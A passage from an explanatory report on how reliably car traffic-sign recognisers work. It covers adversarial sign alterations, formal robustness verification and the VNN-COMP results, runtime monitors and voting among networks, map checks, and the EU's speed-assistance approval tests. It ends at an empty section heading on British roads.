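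Remembering detected signs helps a car when a sign is hidden from it, but makes fake signs more dangerous. If the software checks a fake ten times during an approach, with an independent 10 percent chance of being fooled each time, it will be fooled at least once in 65 percent of approaches, and the car will then remember the fake. The experiments on cars tested only attacks that hide signs, so their low success rate is not evidence that fakes would rarely work.

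The table gives little support to memory as the explanation. None of the six altered stop signs fooled the car without a memory, and the only car that any of them fooled had one. Other differences between the cars' software must also matter.

Three failed attempts to hide a sign are also weak evidence of safety, because an alteration that hides it 63 percent of the time would fail all three times in about 5 percent of experiments. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) in an empty car park, which gave them far longer to detect each sign than on a road. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed and 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but they base this on sales of whole brands, whose models may not all use the same software.

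Even so, the study is good evidence that a success rate measured on a laboratory network does not carry over to cars. It is also good evidence that a car on sale can have a serious weakness that does not show in its ordinary performance, because the vulnerable car recognised every unaltered sign in the test.

### An average error rate against an adversary

An error rate is an average over the signs a car is likely to meet. It measures the effects of weather and wear reasonably well, because these occur regardless of which signs the recogniser misreads. But an adversary picks inputs that the recogniser gets wrong, and an average over ordinary signs contains almost no information about those inputs.

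Suppose a country has a million stop signs and someone alters ten of them in a way that always hides them from one model of car. That model's average miss rate rises by 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the earlier target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which would be hard to detect in any test. But if the cars had no driver, those ten junctions would be extremely dangerous.

The 6.67 percent figure in the study of commercial cars has the same limitation. An adversary who knows the results would choose a combination that works rather than pick one of the 30 at random, so the relevant figure for the owner of the vulnerable car is 100 percent.

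It is reasonable to spend more effort testing for rain and dirt than for stickers, because tampering is rare and a vandal can simply remove a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. Stickers still need some testing, however, because people notice and report a missing sign, whereas an alteration that affects only one model of car could stay in place for a long time. A carmaker also cannot safely assume that tampering will remain rare, because others can copy a published method.

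Testing more alterations helps, but covers only those the testers thought of. A claim that holds for any alteration an adversary chooses must cover the worst case in a precisely defined set of images.

### Proving that a label cannot change

Formal verification attempts to provide such a claim by mathematical proof. The property that researchers usually try to prove is local robustness. A network F is locally robust at an image x if

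F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

The bound ε is the most that any pixel's value may change, on the usual scale from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) gives the example of a pixel with the value 24. If ε is 10, that pixel may take any value from 14 to 34, and every other pixel may vary independently within its own range.

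A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. If each can be any of 21 whole numbers, about 10³⁵⁷⁰ images lie within the bound, too many to test. A verification tool instead looks for a counterexample, an image within the bound for which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

The simplest way to do this is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. For example, a small network might take only two pixels as input, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, each of which may change by up to 1 in either direction. One neuron computes the sum, a = x₁ + x₂, and the other computes the difference, b = x₁ − x₂. The correct class scores a and the wrong class scores b + 0.5, so the correct class wins as long as the margin, a − b − 0.5, is positive.

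| Quantity | Original image | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a = x₁ + x₂ | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| b = x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Margin = a − b − 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 |

To find the lowest value of a sum, the tool uses the lower bound of each term the neuron adds and the upper bound of each term it subtracts. For example, the lowest value of b is 4 − 3 = 1. Many networks also replace a neuron's negative results with zero, but neither neuron here can be negative, so this step changes nothing.

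The lower bound of the margin is −0.5, so the calculation fails to prove that the label is safe, although it is. The bound combines a = 5, which requires x₁ to be 4, with b = 5, which requires x₁ to be 6, and one pixel cannot have both values. The calculation allowed this combination because it tracked only the range of each neuron, not their dependence on the same pixels.

The best tools combine two remedies. The first is to keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the pixels. Here a − b − 0.5 simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 1.5 and 5.5, so the proof succeeds. The second, called branch and bound, is to divide the problem into smaller ones. If x₁ lies between 4 and 5, then a is at least 5 and b is at most 4, so the margin is at least 0.5. If x₁ lies between 5 and 6, the lower bound is again 0.5. These two cases cover every permitted image.

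Both remedies require much more computation in deep networks. The simple calculation made the range of the margin 8 units wide, though its true width is 4. If each of ten layers doubled the width like this, the final range would be about 1,000 times too wide. Exact formulas stop working when a neuron's result may be either positive or negative, because the network follows a different formula on each side of zero. The tool has to approximate such a neuron or treat the two cases separately, and 20 such neurons can produce about a million combinations of cases.

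### Sign networks in the verification competition

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Since 2023 the problems have included three sign classifiers that Postovan and Erașcu developed in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023). Most of the internal numbers in these binarised networks can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and computing time in a car. The most accurate of the three takes up 226 kibibytes, compared with 6,932 for a version with ordinary numbers, and labels 96.45 percent of the German test images correctly.

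For each of the three networks, the researchers chose three test images and five bounds, from 1 to 15, which makes 45 properties to verify. The tools had eight minutes for each. In 2023 no tool proved any of them. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, found 39 counterexamples but also gave three answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The latest competition, in July 2026, had much the same outcome. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties, this time without a wrong answer, and left nine undecided. The second-placed tool refuted 22, and again no tool proved any of the properties.

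These results are more informative about the networks than about the tools. Every counterexample is a real image that the organisers ran through the network. Each of the nine pairs of network and image was tested at five bounds, so nine undecided problems can leave at most one pair without a counterexample. For at least eight of the nine pairs, changing each pixel by no more than 15 out of 255 can change the label. A network can have this weakness even if it labels more than 96 percent of test images correctly.

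Binarised networks may be especially hard to verify, because a neuron can jump from −1 to +1 after a tiny change in its input. The tools did better on other sets of problems. On networks that sort ordinary photographs into 100 and 200 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 of 200 properties respectively. Four tools each settled all 39 properties in another set, named after a Chinese sign dataset and the YOLO family of detectors, by proving 11 and refuting 28. Comparisons between sets are only rough, because the organisers of some sets left out problems that were too easy.

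Verification tools can be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, while α,β-CROWN gave only one out of more than 3,000 answers. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second overall and gave none.

Rounding causes some errors. Mathematical arguments are usually based on exact numbers, but computers round them, and a different order of calculation can change the result near a boundary. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as right. In 2026 the organisers required the altered image to be within the bound, with no tolerance.

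A carmaker can quickly check a counterexample by running it through the network. A proof is harder to check because the tool normally reports only that it found one. Ladner and colleagues list a requirement that tools output proofs others can check as a long-term goal.

### What a proof covers and what it leaves open

A successful proof is stronger than any test because it covers every image within the bound, including those an adversary might choose. But the bound poorly describes what happens on a road.

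Suppose the digits on a speed-limit sign have a brightness of 30 and the background has a brightness of 220. If each pixel's brightness may change by up to 95, both can become 125, which leaves a blank grey disc. A sign with a different number but the same brightnesses can become the same disc, so no recogniser can classify every permitted image correctly. Haze that raises the digits to 130 and the background to 230 leaves the number easy to read, but it changes the digits by 100, which is outside the bound. Any bound wide enough to include this haze also includes the blank disc.

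Stickers are a problem for the same reason. They change a small part of the sign a great deal, and the usual property covers only small changes, even if those are made everywhere. Proving that property for a bound of 15 would not show that the recogniser withstands the alterations that fooled the car in the NDSS study.

Engineers can choose a more realistic property. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers connected the network to an image generator, so the tools had to handle only the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings, rather than every pixel separately. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and refuting one. A sign recogniser could have a similar generator with one number for the density of haze. The proof would apply only to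 images that the generator can produce, so the carmaker would also have to show that these images resemble signs in real haze.

Robustness is also different from correctness. The definition compares the network's output for an altered image with its output for the original, so a network that classifies a 20 limit sign as a 70 for every image within the bound is provably robust. A network that labels every sign as a 60 is robust at every image and for every bound. Verification tools can use the true label instead, as Postovan and Erașcu did, but the proof still covers only images that someone has labelled.

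A proof for one image does not cover other signs, so the sample sizes for statistical tests still apply. Showing that fewer than one sign in 5,000 lacks the property would again take about 15,000 independent signs, with a successful proof for every one.

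## Catching the recogniser's mistakes before the car acts on them

Tests and proofs leave some errors undiscovered, but a carmaker can still try to keep the car from acting on them. If the recogniser misreads 2 percent of signs and other components stop 99 of every 100 wrong readings, the car acts on a wrong reading for only one sign in 5,000.

A safeguard of this kind can let a wrong reading through (a missed alarm) or block a correct one (a false alarm). Because most readings are correct, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a safeguard catches 90 percent of wrong readings and blocks 5 percent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 signs, the recogniser misreads 20, and the safeguard stops 18 of these. It also blocks 49 of the 980 correct readings, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

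### Refusing uncertain readings

The recogniser gives each type of sign a probability, so the simplest safeguard is for the software to withhold a reading when the highest probability is below a threshold. Cireşan and colleagues tried this with the committee of 25 networks that won the German competition. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages and the number of test images, 12,630.

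| Confidence required | Images refused | Error rate on the rest | Errors left | Correct readings refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 percent | 68 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 percent | 0.24 percent | about 30 | about 90 |
| 0.94 | 6.67 percent | 0.01 percent | 1 | about 775 |

The method worked because the committee's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. Removing the first errors meant refusing about two correct readings for each. Raising the threshold from 0.51 to 0.94 removed 29 more errors but meant refusing about 716 more images, or about 25 for each error.

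Both thresholds seem to come from the test results themselves. The researchers mention no separate images for choosing them, and 0.94 is the value that left a single error. On new signs, some errors will probably have a confidence above 0.94, so the true error rate is likely to be above 0.01 percent. A carmaker should choose the threshold on one set of signs and measure the result on another. Confidence is also unreliable for signs that are missing from the classifier's list.

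Refusing a doubtful reading leaves the car without one. If refusals count as errors, the stricter threshold raises the committee's error rate from 0.54 to about 6.7 percent. A refusal matters less in a moving car, which can often wait for a better image. But if every image of a dirty sign is doubtful, the car has to act without a reading.

When the recogniser refuses a reading, the car could keep the previous limit, which is dangerous if the unread sign marks the start of a 30 zone. It could blank the display, but cruise control would still need a speed. It could also slow down, which is reasonable in a town but risky on a motorway. Refusing a reading helps only if the car's response is less harmful than acting on a wrong reading. On the German images, the move from 0.51 to 0.94 is worthwhile only if a wrong reading is at least 25 times as harmful as a missing one. That may be true of a 20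 sign read as 70, but it is unlikely to be true of a stop sign if a driverless car carries on when it has no reading.

### Voting among several networks

Engineers can also run several different networks on the same image and combine their answers, an approach called N-version machine learning. Gao and colleagues did this with three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, which they trained separately on the same German images.

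The researchers compared several ways of combining the networks' answers. In a majority vote, each network names one sign and the most frequent answer wins. In a soft vote, the software adds up the probabilities the networks give to each sign. For the weighted versions, the researchers set each network's weight in inverse proportion to its risk score, in which dangerous confusions count ten times as much as minor ones. EfficientNetB0, the safest network, received a weight of 0.573, compared with 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

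With these weights, a weighted vote on single answers is pointless, because EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight and the other two networks can never outvote it. A weighted soft vote also counts how sure each network is. Suppose a sign shows a limit of 20. EfficientNetB0 gives a probability of 55 percent to 70 and 45 percent to 20, while VGG16 is 90 percent sure of 20 and AlexNet is 80 percent sure. The weighted total is 0.63 for 20 and 0.37 for 70, so the two weaker networks correct EfficientNetB0's mistake.

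The researchers used half of the German test images to set the weights and the other half to count errors. For a later experiment, they divided the images again at random.

| Method | Accuracy, first division | Serious and minor errors, first division | Serious and minor errors, second division |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13 percent | 17 and 27 | 16 and 25 |
| Majority vote | 97.88 percent | 17 and 56 | 16 and 60 |
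| Soft vote | 98.32 percent | 14 and 47 | 15 and 52 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40 percent | 11 and 24 | 14 and 28 |

The weighted soft vote made the fewest serious errors in both divisions, but the improvement shrank from six errors to two, and in the second it made slightly more minor errors than EfficientNetB0 alone. The second result does not independently confirm the first, because both divisions use the same 12,630 images. Each division probably put pictures of the same physical sign in both halves, so the researchers may have set the weights partly on signs they later used for testing.

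The gain was larger on images with small changes calculated to mislead the networks. Under the stronger of two attacks, at its milder setting, EfficientNetB0 made 118 serious errors and the weighted soft vote made 48. But the vote was only 62 percent accurate on these images, compared with 57 percent for the best single network. The researchers mostly compare the vote with AlexNet, which made 539 serious errors. That comparison overstates the benefit for a carmaker already using the best of the three networks.

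### Why networks fail together

Voting would help much more if the networks made their mistakes independently. Suppose three networks each misread 2 percent of images. The probability that at least two of them are wrong about the same image is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

or about one image in 850. Now suppose that half of each network's errors are on images that all three misread, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and that the rest are independent. At least two networks are then wrong about slightly more than 1 percent of images, nearly nine times as many.

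| Errors of the three networks | At least two wrong | All three wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.12 percent | 0.0008 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Half on shared images | 1.03 percent | 1.00 percent | 4.0 percent |
| All on shared images | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |

Gao and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. In the first division, their three networks misread 5.83, 2.63 and 1.87 percent of images. If these errors had been independent, at least two networks would have misread the same image in 0.31 percent of cases. The majority vote, which can only be wrong when at least two networks are, misread 2.12 percent. Joint failures were therefore at least about seven times as common as they would have been if the errors were independent. The majority vote also did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone, because the two weaker networks sometimes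 outvoted it when it was right.

Networks trained on the same pictures share the gaps in those pictures. If few of the pictures show signs in low sun, none of the networks learns to read such signs well. *Exploring new ways* (Wald, Ulrich and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks also tend to learn similar visual features even when trained independently. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same small sample of everyday photographs. Errors were strongly correlated between networks of similar design, but only weakly between most models of different kinds.

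It is hard to make similar networks make different mistakes. Wald and colleagues trained networks to represent images in dissimilar ways, but this reduced the overlap between their errors only slightly. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) reports that pushing three networks of one design to give different predictions made the group no better at handling degraded images. Changing the training method seems more promising, since *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that errors overlap less the more the methods differ.

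A carmaker can measure how much the networks' errors overlap before it chooses a voting rule. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested two measures of this on detectors in a driving simulator. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one network is right, and certainty is the share in which all of them are. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two, since no rule can recover an answer that every network got wrong. In the example with half the errors on shared images, coverage is 99 percent, so even a perfect voting rule would be wrong 1 percent of the time. A supplier that advertises three networks should therefore report their coverage on difficult signs as well as the accuracy of each.

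### An upper bound for each reading

A runtime monitor checks whether each reading can be trusted while the car is driving. Groß and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, tested one called an uncertainty wrapper on their degraded images of German signs. The wrapper uses conditions such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens to estimate the probability that each reading is wrong, and it needs no access to the recogniser's inner workings.

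The engineers first train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts images into groups with similar error rates. They then run the recogniser on a separate set of calibration images, count its errors in each group, and use the counts to calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate. For a group of 1,000 independent images with no errors, the bound is about 0.7 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. In use, the wrapper finds the group for the current image and reports its bound. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate "dependable" if it is a justified upper bound of this kind. A second part of the wrapper can check whether the car is within its operating conditions, for instance by comparing its satellite position with the borders of Germany. Groß and colleagues left this part out of their experiment.

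Their version also uses the earlier images of the same sign. It measures how many of them support the current answer, how many different answers the recogniser has given, how long the series is, and how certain the supporting readings were. Agreement with the current answer and certainty were the most useful measures, and together they worked as well as all four.

For 65.9 percent of readings, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72 percent. The paper does not report rates of missed and false alarms, but they can be roughly estimated from its figures if the guarantee holds. Suppose the car accepts only this safest group of readings. The recogniser, voting over successive images, is wrong in 5.57 percent of all cases. Errors among the accepted readings make up at most 0.47 percent of all cases, so the wrapper stops at least 91 percent of the errors. It also refuses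 about 30 percent of the correct readings. A more lenient threshold would refuse fewer correct readings but let more errors through.

The guarantee is also weaker than its 99.9 percent confidence level suggests, because the calibration images show only 392 physical signs, each under many combinations of artificial weather. If errors depended only on the sign, even a perfect result on all 392 would give an upper bound on the error rate of 1.7 percent at that confidence level, more than twice the wrapper's 0.72 percent. The wrapper can account for rain on the lens or dirt on the sign only if the car can measure them.

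### Comparing new images with the training data

SafeML, another kind of monitor, measures how far incoming data differ from the recogniser's training data. In the original method, the software collects a batch of inputs, compares its statistical distribution with that of the training data, and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This can reveal a distribution shift even when the correct labels are unknown.

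The batch has to be large enough for a reliable comparison. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Keep your Distance* that they needed 120 samples in a driving simulation, which took four seconds to collect. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 120 metres in that time and may already have passed the sign. The method is therefore better for detecting lasting changes, such as fog or a move to a foreign country, than for catching a single misread sign.

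Farhad and colleagues also tried SafeML on German signs. Their classifier was 99.73 percent accurate and made too few errors for a test, so they left one class of sign out of its training, which reduced its accuracy to 97.5 percent. SafeML then completely separated the wrong readings from the correct ones. But most of the wrong readings were of the omitted class, and the researchers had sorted the readings into wrong and correct groups before comparing them. Readings in a moving car can't be sorted this way, so a batch would contain a few errors among many correct readings, and the errors would be much harder to detect.

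A newer version checks one image at a time. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated line of automated cars following a human-driven car. When the recogniser reads a sign as a speed limit of 60, for example, the software compares the image's red, green and blue values with those of the training images for that limit. It flags the reading as unreliable if a statistical test finds a significant difference in any colour.

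The result goes into a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain facts through conditional probabilities. The network combines the reading and SafeML's flag with the car's speed, its distance from the car in front and the quality of its sensors, and gives a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the recogniser. In one case, speed and distance were acceptable but SafeML flagged the reading. A critical failure was the most probable state, with a probability of 54 percent, and the car switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without SafeML, the network had no information about whether a reading was doubtful, and it rated some situations with a misread sign as most probably fully safe.

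The published examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give error rates for the SafeML monitor. The researchers concentrated on misread signs and list ten cases with SafeML in use. It flagged eight, but two of those eight signs had been read correctly. The researchers call such false alarms harmless because the car falls back to a safe mode, but whether they are harmless depends on how often they happen and what the traffic behind does. The researchers also acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

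A more basic reason to expect both kinds of failure is that the comparison uses the amounts of each colour and ignores where they are in the picture. Signs for limits of 30 and 80 contain nearly the same amounts of red, white and black, so the test cannot detect when the recogniser confuses them. It flags unusual pictures, such as the dark, low-contrast image that led to one of the errors it caught, so it could also flag a correctly read sign in the same poor light.

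### How often monitors raise false alarms

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of error for three other monitors, attached to a small network that reads German signs. One monitor examines the input image, one the activity inside the network and one the confidence of its output. Each had to detect images unlike the training data. The table gives the percentage of ordinary images that set off a false alarm, then the percentage of unusual images the monitor missed.

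| What the monitor examines | Belgian signs | Heavy snow | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 50 and 49 | 0 and 29 | 93 and 29 |
| Activity inside the network | 61 and 11 | 83 and 16 | 84 and 16 |
| Confidence of the output | 99 and 0 | 85 and 2 | 98 and 2 |

The input monitor did well in snow and very badly in fog, so a good result in one kind of weather is weak evidence of how it will do in another. The output monitor missed almost nothing, but only because it raised an alarm on nearly every image.

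The researchers also measured how each monitor affected the whole system on ordinary images, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors rejected so many correct readings. The network and the monitors are old, and newer ones may do much better, but every carmaker should repeat the comparison with and without the monitor.

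False alarms remain a problem in recent work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three types of monitor for a system that uses a camera to help aircraft land. Together they prevented nearly as many hazards as the sum of what each prevented alone, which suggests they caught different errors. But each additional monitor made the system available less often. Lost availability is harder to recover from in a car than in an aircraft, which can abandon a landing and try again, because the car has usually passed the sign within a few seconds.

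### Maps and plausibility checks

Software can catch some mistakes without statistics. It can reject a speed limit that does not exist in the country, or flag a limit of 120 on a narrow residential street. It can also check that a sign grows larger as the car approaches and then leaves the picture at the edge, as a solid object should. If the sign disappears before reaching the edge, the detector has probably lost it.

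*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a check of this kind on pedestrians and other objects. The monitor raised an alarm, for example, when a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area ahead. It caught 29 of 31 failures that the system had not detected, and gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, a car that checked 20 signs a day would have a false alarm on most days. Such a check also cannot detect a wrong label that is plausible and steady, such as when the recogniser reads a 60 sign as 80 throughout the approach.

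A map can catch some of these errors because it fails for different reasons. Rain and dirt may affect every network that uses the same camera, but they do not affect a stored speed limit. A map can also help with signs that do not apply to the car. If the camera reads the 60 beside a motorway exit and the map gives 120 for the main carriageway, that is a good reason for the software to ignore the 60.

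The same rule is dangerous at roadworks. Suppose a temporary sign lowers the limit from 120 to 60 and the recogniser reads it correctly. If the map is out of date and the software gives it priority over the camera, the safeguard overrides the correct reading and the car continues at 120 past people working on the road.

When the camera and the map disagree, the choice between them depends on how often each is wrong at that kind of place. The table shows how often the camera is right in a disagreement, if it is right 98 percent of the time overall and its errors are independent of the map's. The map's accuracy in each row is an assumption, and the table leaves out the rare cases in which both are wrong.

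| Type of road | Map is right | Camera is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rarely changes | 99.5 percent | 20 percent |
| Limit sometimes changes | 95 percent | 72 percent |
| Roadworks | 50 percent | 98 percent |

Always preferring the same source will therefore be wrong somewhere. Software could give the map less weight when its data are old or when the camera sees cones and temporary lane markings. It could also accept a limit only when both sources agree. On the middle type of road, both would be wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time, but the car would have no confirmed limit for almost 7 percent of signs. Choosing the lower of the two limits would prevent the error at the roadworks but would also make the car slow down for the sign at the exit.

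A map is much less useful as a check if it was built using the same recogniser. Some signs are hard to read in every image, and a manufacturer that builds its map from its own cars' readings may store misreadings of them. The next car would then misread the sign and find the same error in the map.

### The driver as a design assumption

When the software rejects a reading and the map does not settle what the sign says, a car with a driver can leave the decision to the driver. The designers then assume that the driver has seen the sign, notices that the car has no reading and has time to act. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs three seconds to react travels 90 metres before doing anything.

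Drivers' errors may also coincide with the recogniser's, because snow on a sign or a low sun behind it makes the sign hard for both to read. If drivers overlook 10 percent of all signs but 50 percent of those the recogniser misreads, a designer who uses the average will expect drivers to miss only a fifth as many of the recogniser's errors as they really do. The carmaker should therefore write down the share of errors it expects drivers to correct, and test that figure on the signs its recogniser most often misreads.

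## The European approval test and how approved cars did on British roads

Every new car sold in the EU since 7 July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), so European regulators have had to decide how accurately these systems must identify speed limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests that a model must pass before it goes on sale. The central requirement is that the system determine the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the distance on a road drive. The driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit, and the car's manual must explain this.

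### The sign test and the road test

A testing organisation called a technical service examines the car for the approval authority. For the test of individual signs, the service chooses at least three different speed-limit signs that show a number, including one on an electronic display, and places them where the car's map has no record of them. The car has a clear view of each sign for at least one second and passes it at a speed above the limit shown. It must display the correct limit no later than two seconds after passing each sign.

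The technical service also chooses at least three signs that set a limit without stating it, such as the sign at the entry to a town. It may use results from the road drive for these signs. For all the other signs in an official catalogue of European speed-limit signs, the manufacturer only has to submit documents. The regulation does not require repeat runs past any sign.

A recogniser that misreads one sign in five would have about an even chance of reading all three signs correctly. By the formula for a test without errors, three correct readings show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 63 percent.

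The road test covers 400 km of public roads in a single loop. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15 percent of the driving must be in darkness.

The car must have the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance overall and at least 80 percent on each of the three types of road. It may therefore have the wrong limit for up to 40 of the 400 km. If 100 km of the route are in towns, up to 20 km of the errors can be in towns.

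The technical service can end the drive after 300 km if the running score has stayed within 5 percent over the last 50 km. That condition is easy to meet, because an average over a long distance changes slowly. A car that scored 95 percent over the first 250 km would have to be wrong for more than 17 of the next 50 km to fail the condition. The technical service may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test.

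The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route in advance. They must choose it so that the result depends on the system's performance and not on "an extreme route choice". This requirement protects the manufacturer from an impossible test, but the joint agreement also gives it a say in how hard the test will be. The regulation sets no minimum number of speed-limit changes, so one model's test could include many more than another's.

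Suppose the route has 30 changes of limit per 100 km, or 120 in all. If the imagined recogniser got 2 percent of them wrong, it would make two or three errors. Even if each error lasted until the next change, the car would be right for about 98 percent of the distance, far above the pass mark. The recogniser is more likely to fail the sign test, where it has about a one in nine chance of misreading at least one of the six signs. Neither test could show that it meets a target of one error in 5,000 signs, because even a perfect score on all 120 changes would only give an upper bound of about 2.5 percent on its error rate.

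### Conditions the test leaves out

The requirements apply only to signs that have the standard design and position, show no significant damage, and are free of leaves, snow and dirt. They do not apply when the sun blinds the camera, or when fog, heavy rain or snow makes signs hard to see. In the road test, the total distance includes only roads where a sign in good condition sets the limit or where the national default applies. A stretch of road after a dirty sign may therefore have no effect on the car's result.

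The system may also ignore circumstances that change the national limit, such as rain, the time of day or towing a trailer, and assume the most common case instead. In a country with a lower motorway limit in the rain, a car that always displays the dry-weather limit counts as correct in the test.

The manufacturer must ensure that the system stays this reliable for at least 14 years after the car is built. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer an update at least once a year, free for the first seven years. It may charge for later updates, so an older car's map could be out of date if the owner does not pay. The regulation lets inspectors check the failure warning light and the integrity of the software at periodic roadworthiness tests. It does not require them to measure accuracy again, so a system that slowly gets worse could pass every inspection.

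### Why regulators accepted 90 percent

In the memorandum and introductory text of the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021), the Commission notes that signs can be missing, vandalised or wrongly placed, that the weather can be bad, and that some speed rules are complicated. It therefore treats ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and holds the driver responsible at all times. It adds that the rules should not require the system to do more than an average driver can, or to have the abilities of a self-driving car.

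The regulation also limits the harm that a wrong reading can do. An acoustic warning may last no more than five seconds. If the system slows the car instead, it may reduce its speed by no more than 3 metres per second every second, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch ISA off until they next start the car. If the system reads the limit as 30 when it is 50, the driver gets an unnecessary warning or a loss of speed that they can stop. If it reads the limit as 50 when it is 30, the driver gets no help but is no worse off than in a car without ISA, provided they are still watching for signs.

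This is a good argument for tolerating errors in a warning system, but it does not fully explain the 90 percent pass mark. Vandalised signs and bad weather would be good reasons for a low pass mark if the test included them, but it leaves them out. It mostly covers signs in good condition and reasonable visibility, where an attentive driver would rarely be wrong for one kilometre in ten.

The argument is also weaker when cruise control uses the same reading, because a reading that is too high can then make the car accelerate. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted such acceleration banned unless the driver confirms the new speed. The adopted rules for ISA's speed control contain no such ban.

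### A stricter draft

An earlier draft of the rules, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/...* (2020), was stricter because it also counted what happened at each sign. ETSC marked its proposed changes on this draft. The table compares the draft, ETSC's proposals and the rule the Commission adopted.

| Requirement | Draft | Proposed change | Adopted rule |
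|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limit, by distance | 90 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent, and 80 percent on each type of road |
| Correct limit, by signs passed | 90 percent | 99 percent for signs with a number, 95 percent for others | None |
| False detections per 100 km | At most 2 | At most 2, including errors from the map | None |
| Time allowed after passing a sign | 2 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2 seconds |
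| Signs with a number in the sign test | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Period of reliability | 10 years after production of the model ends | Until the owner scraps the car | 14 years after the car is built |

ETSC argued for a high pass mark because the calculation leaves out signs in poor condition, so cars would do worse on real roads than in the test, perhaps much worse where signs are badly maintained. It asked for 99 percent on signs with a number because drivers are unlikely to accept a system that misreads signs they can easily read themselves. It allowed more errors on signs without a number, which are harder for software to interpret. ETSC cites mapmakers who say these signs set 60 percent of Europe's speed limits.

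The Commission's first draft proposed giving the car 10 metres after a sign to determine the limit, or 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. In two seconds, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. Under the adopted rule, a car that enters a 30 zone at 50 km/h can travel for five seconds, or about 70 metres, before the acoustic warning has to sound. ETSC pointed out that a driver could pass through an entire school zone before slowing to the limit.

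ETSC also wanted the route to pass at least one school, and 30 percent of the urban distance to be in residential areas. It proposed at least five tests in difficult situations with more than one sign in view. The adopted rule includes none of these proposals. The sign test requires the technical service to place signs so that the camera sees only one at a time, so it cannot show whether a car on the motorway wrongly adopts the 60 limit from a sign beside the exit lane. The road test can show this only if the agreed route has such an exit.

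The Commission's memorandum gives no reason for dropping the count of signs, but it mentions that participants in the consultation had brought up the required performance rates, which can be "particularly challenging" for signs without a number. Without a count of false detections, a car that briefly shows a wrong limit several times on a long motorway drive loses very little, because each error covers only a short distance.

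The requirements have not changed since 2021. The only amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.6.2023* (2023), corrects certain language versions. The Commission planned to use information from manufacturers to assess, by the end of 2025, how well ISA works. But manufacturers only have to report how much people drive with the system on, how often they override the limit, and how long they leave the system on, not how often the limit was wrong. The Commission has also committed to a broader review in 2027 of the General Safety Regulation, the law that makes ISA mandatory (ETSC, 2026).

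### Three cars on British roads

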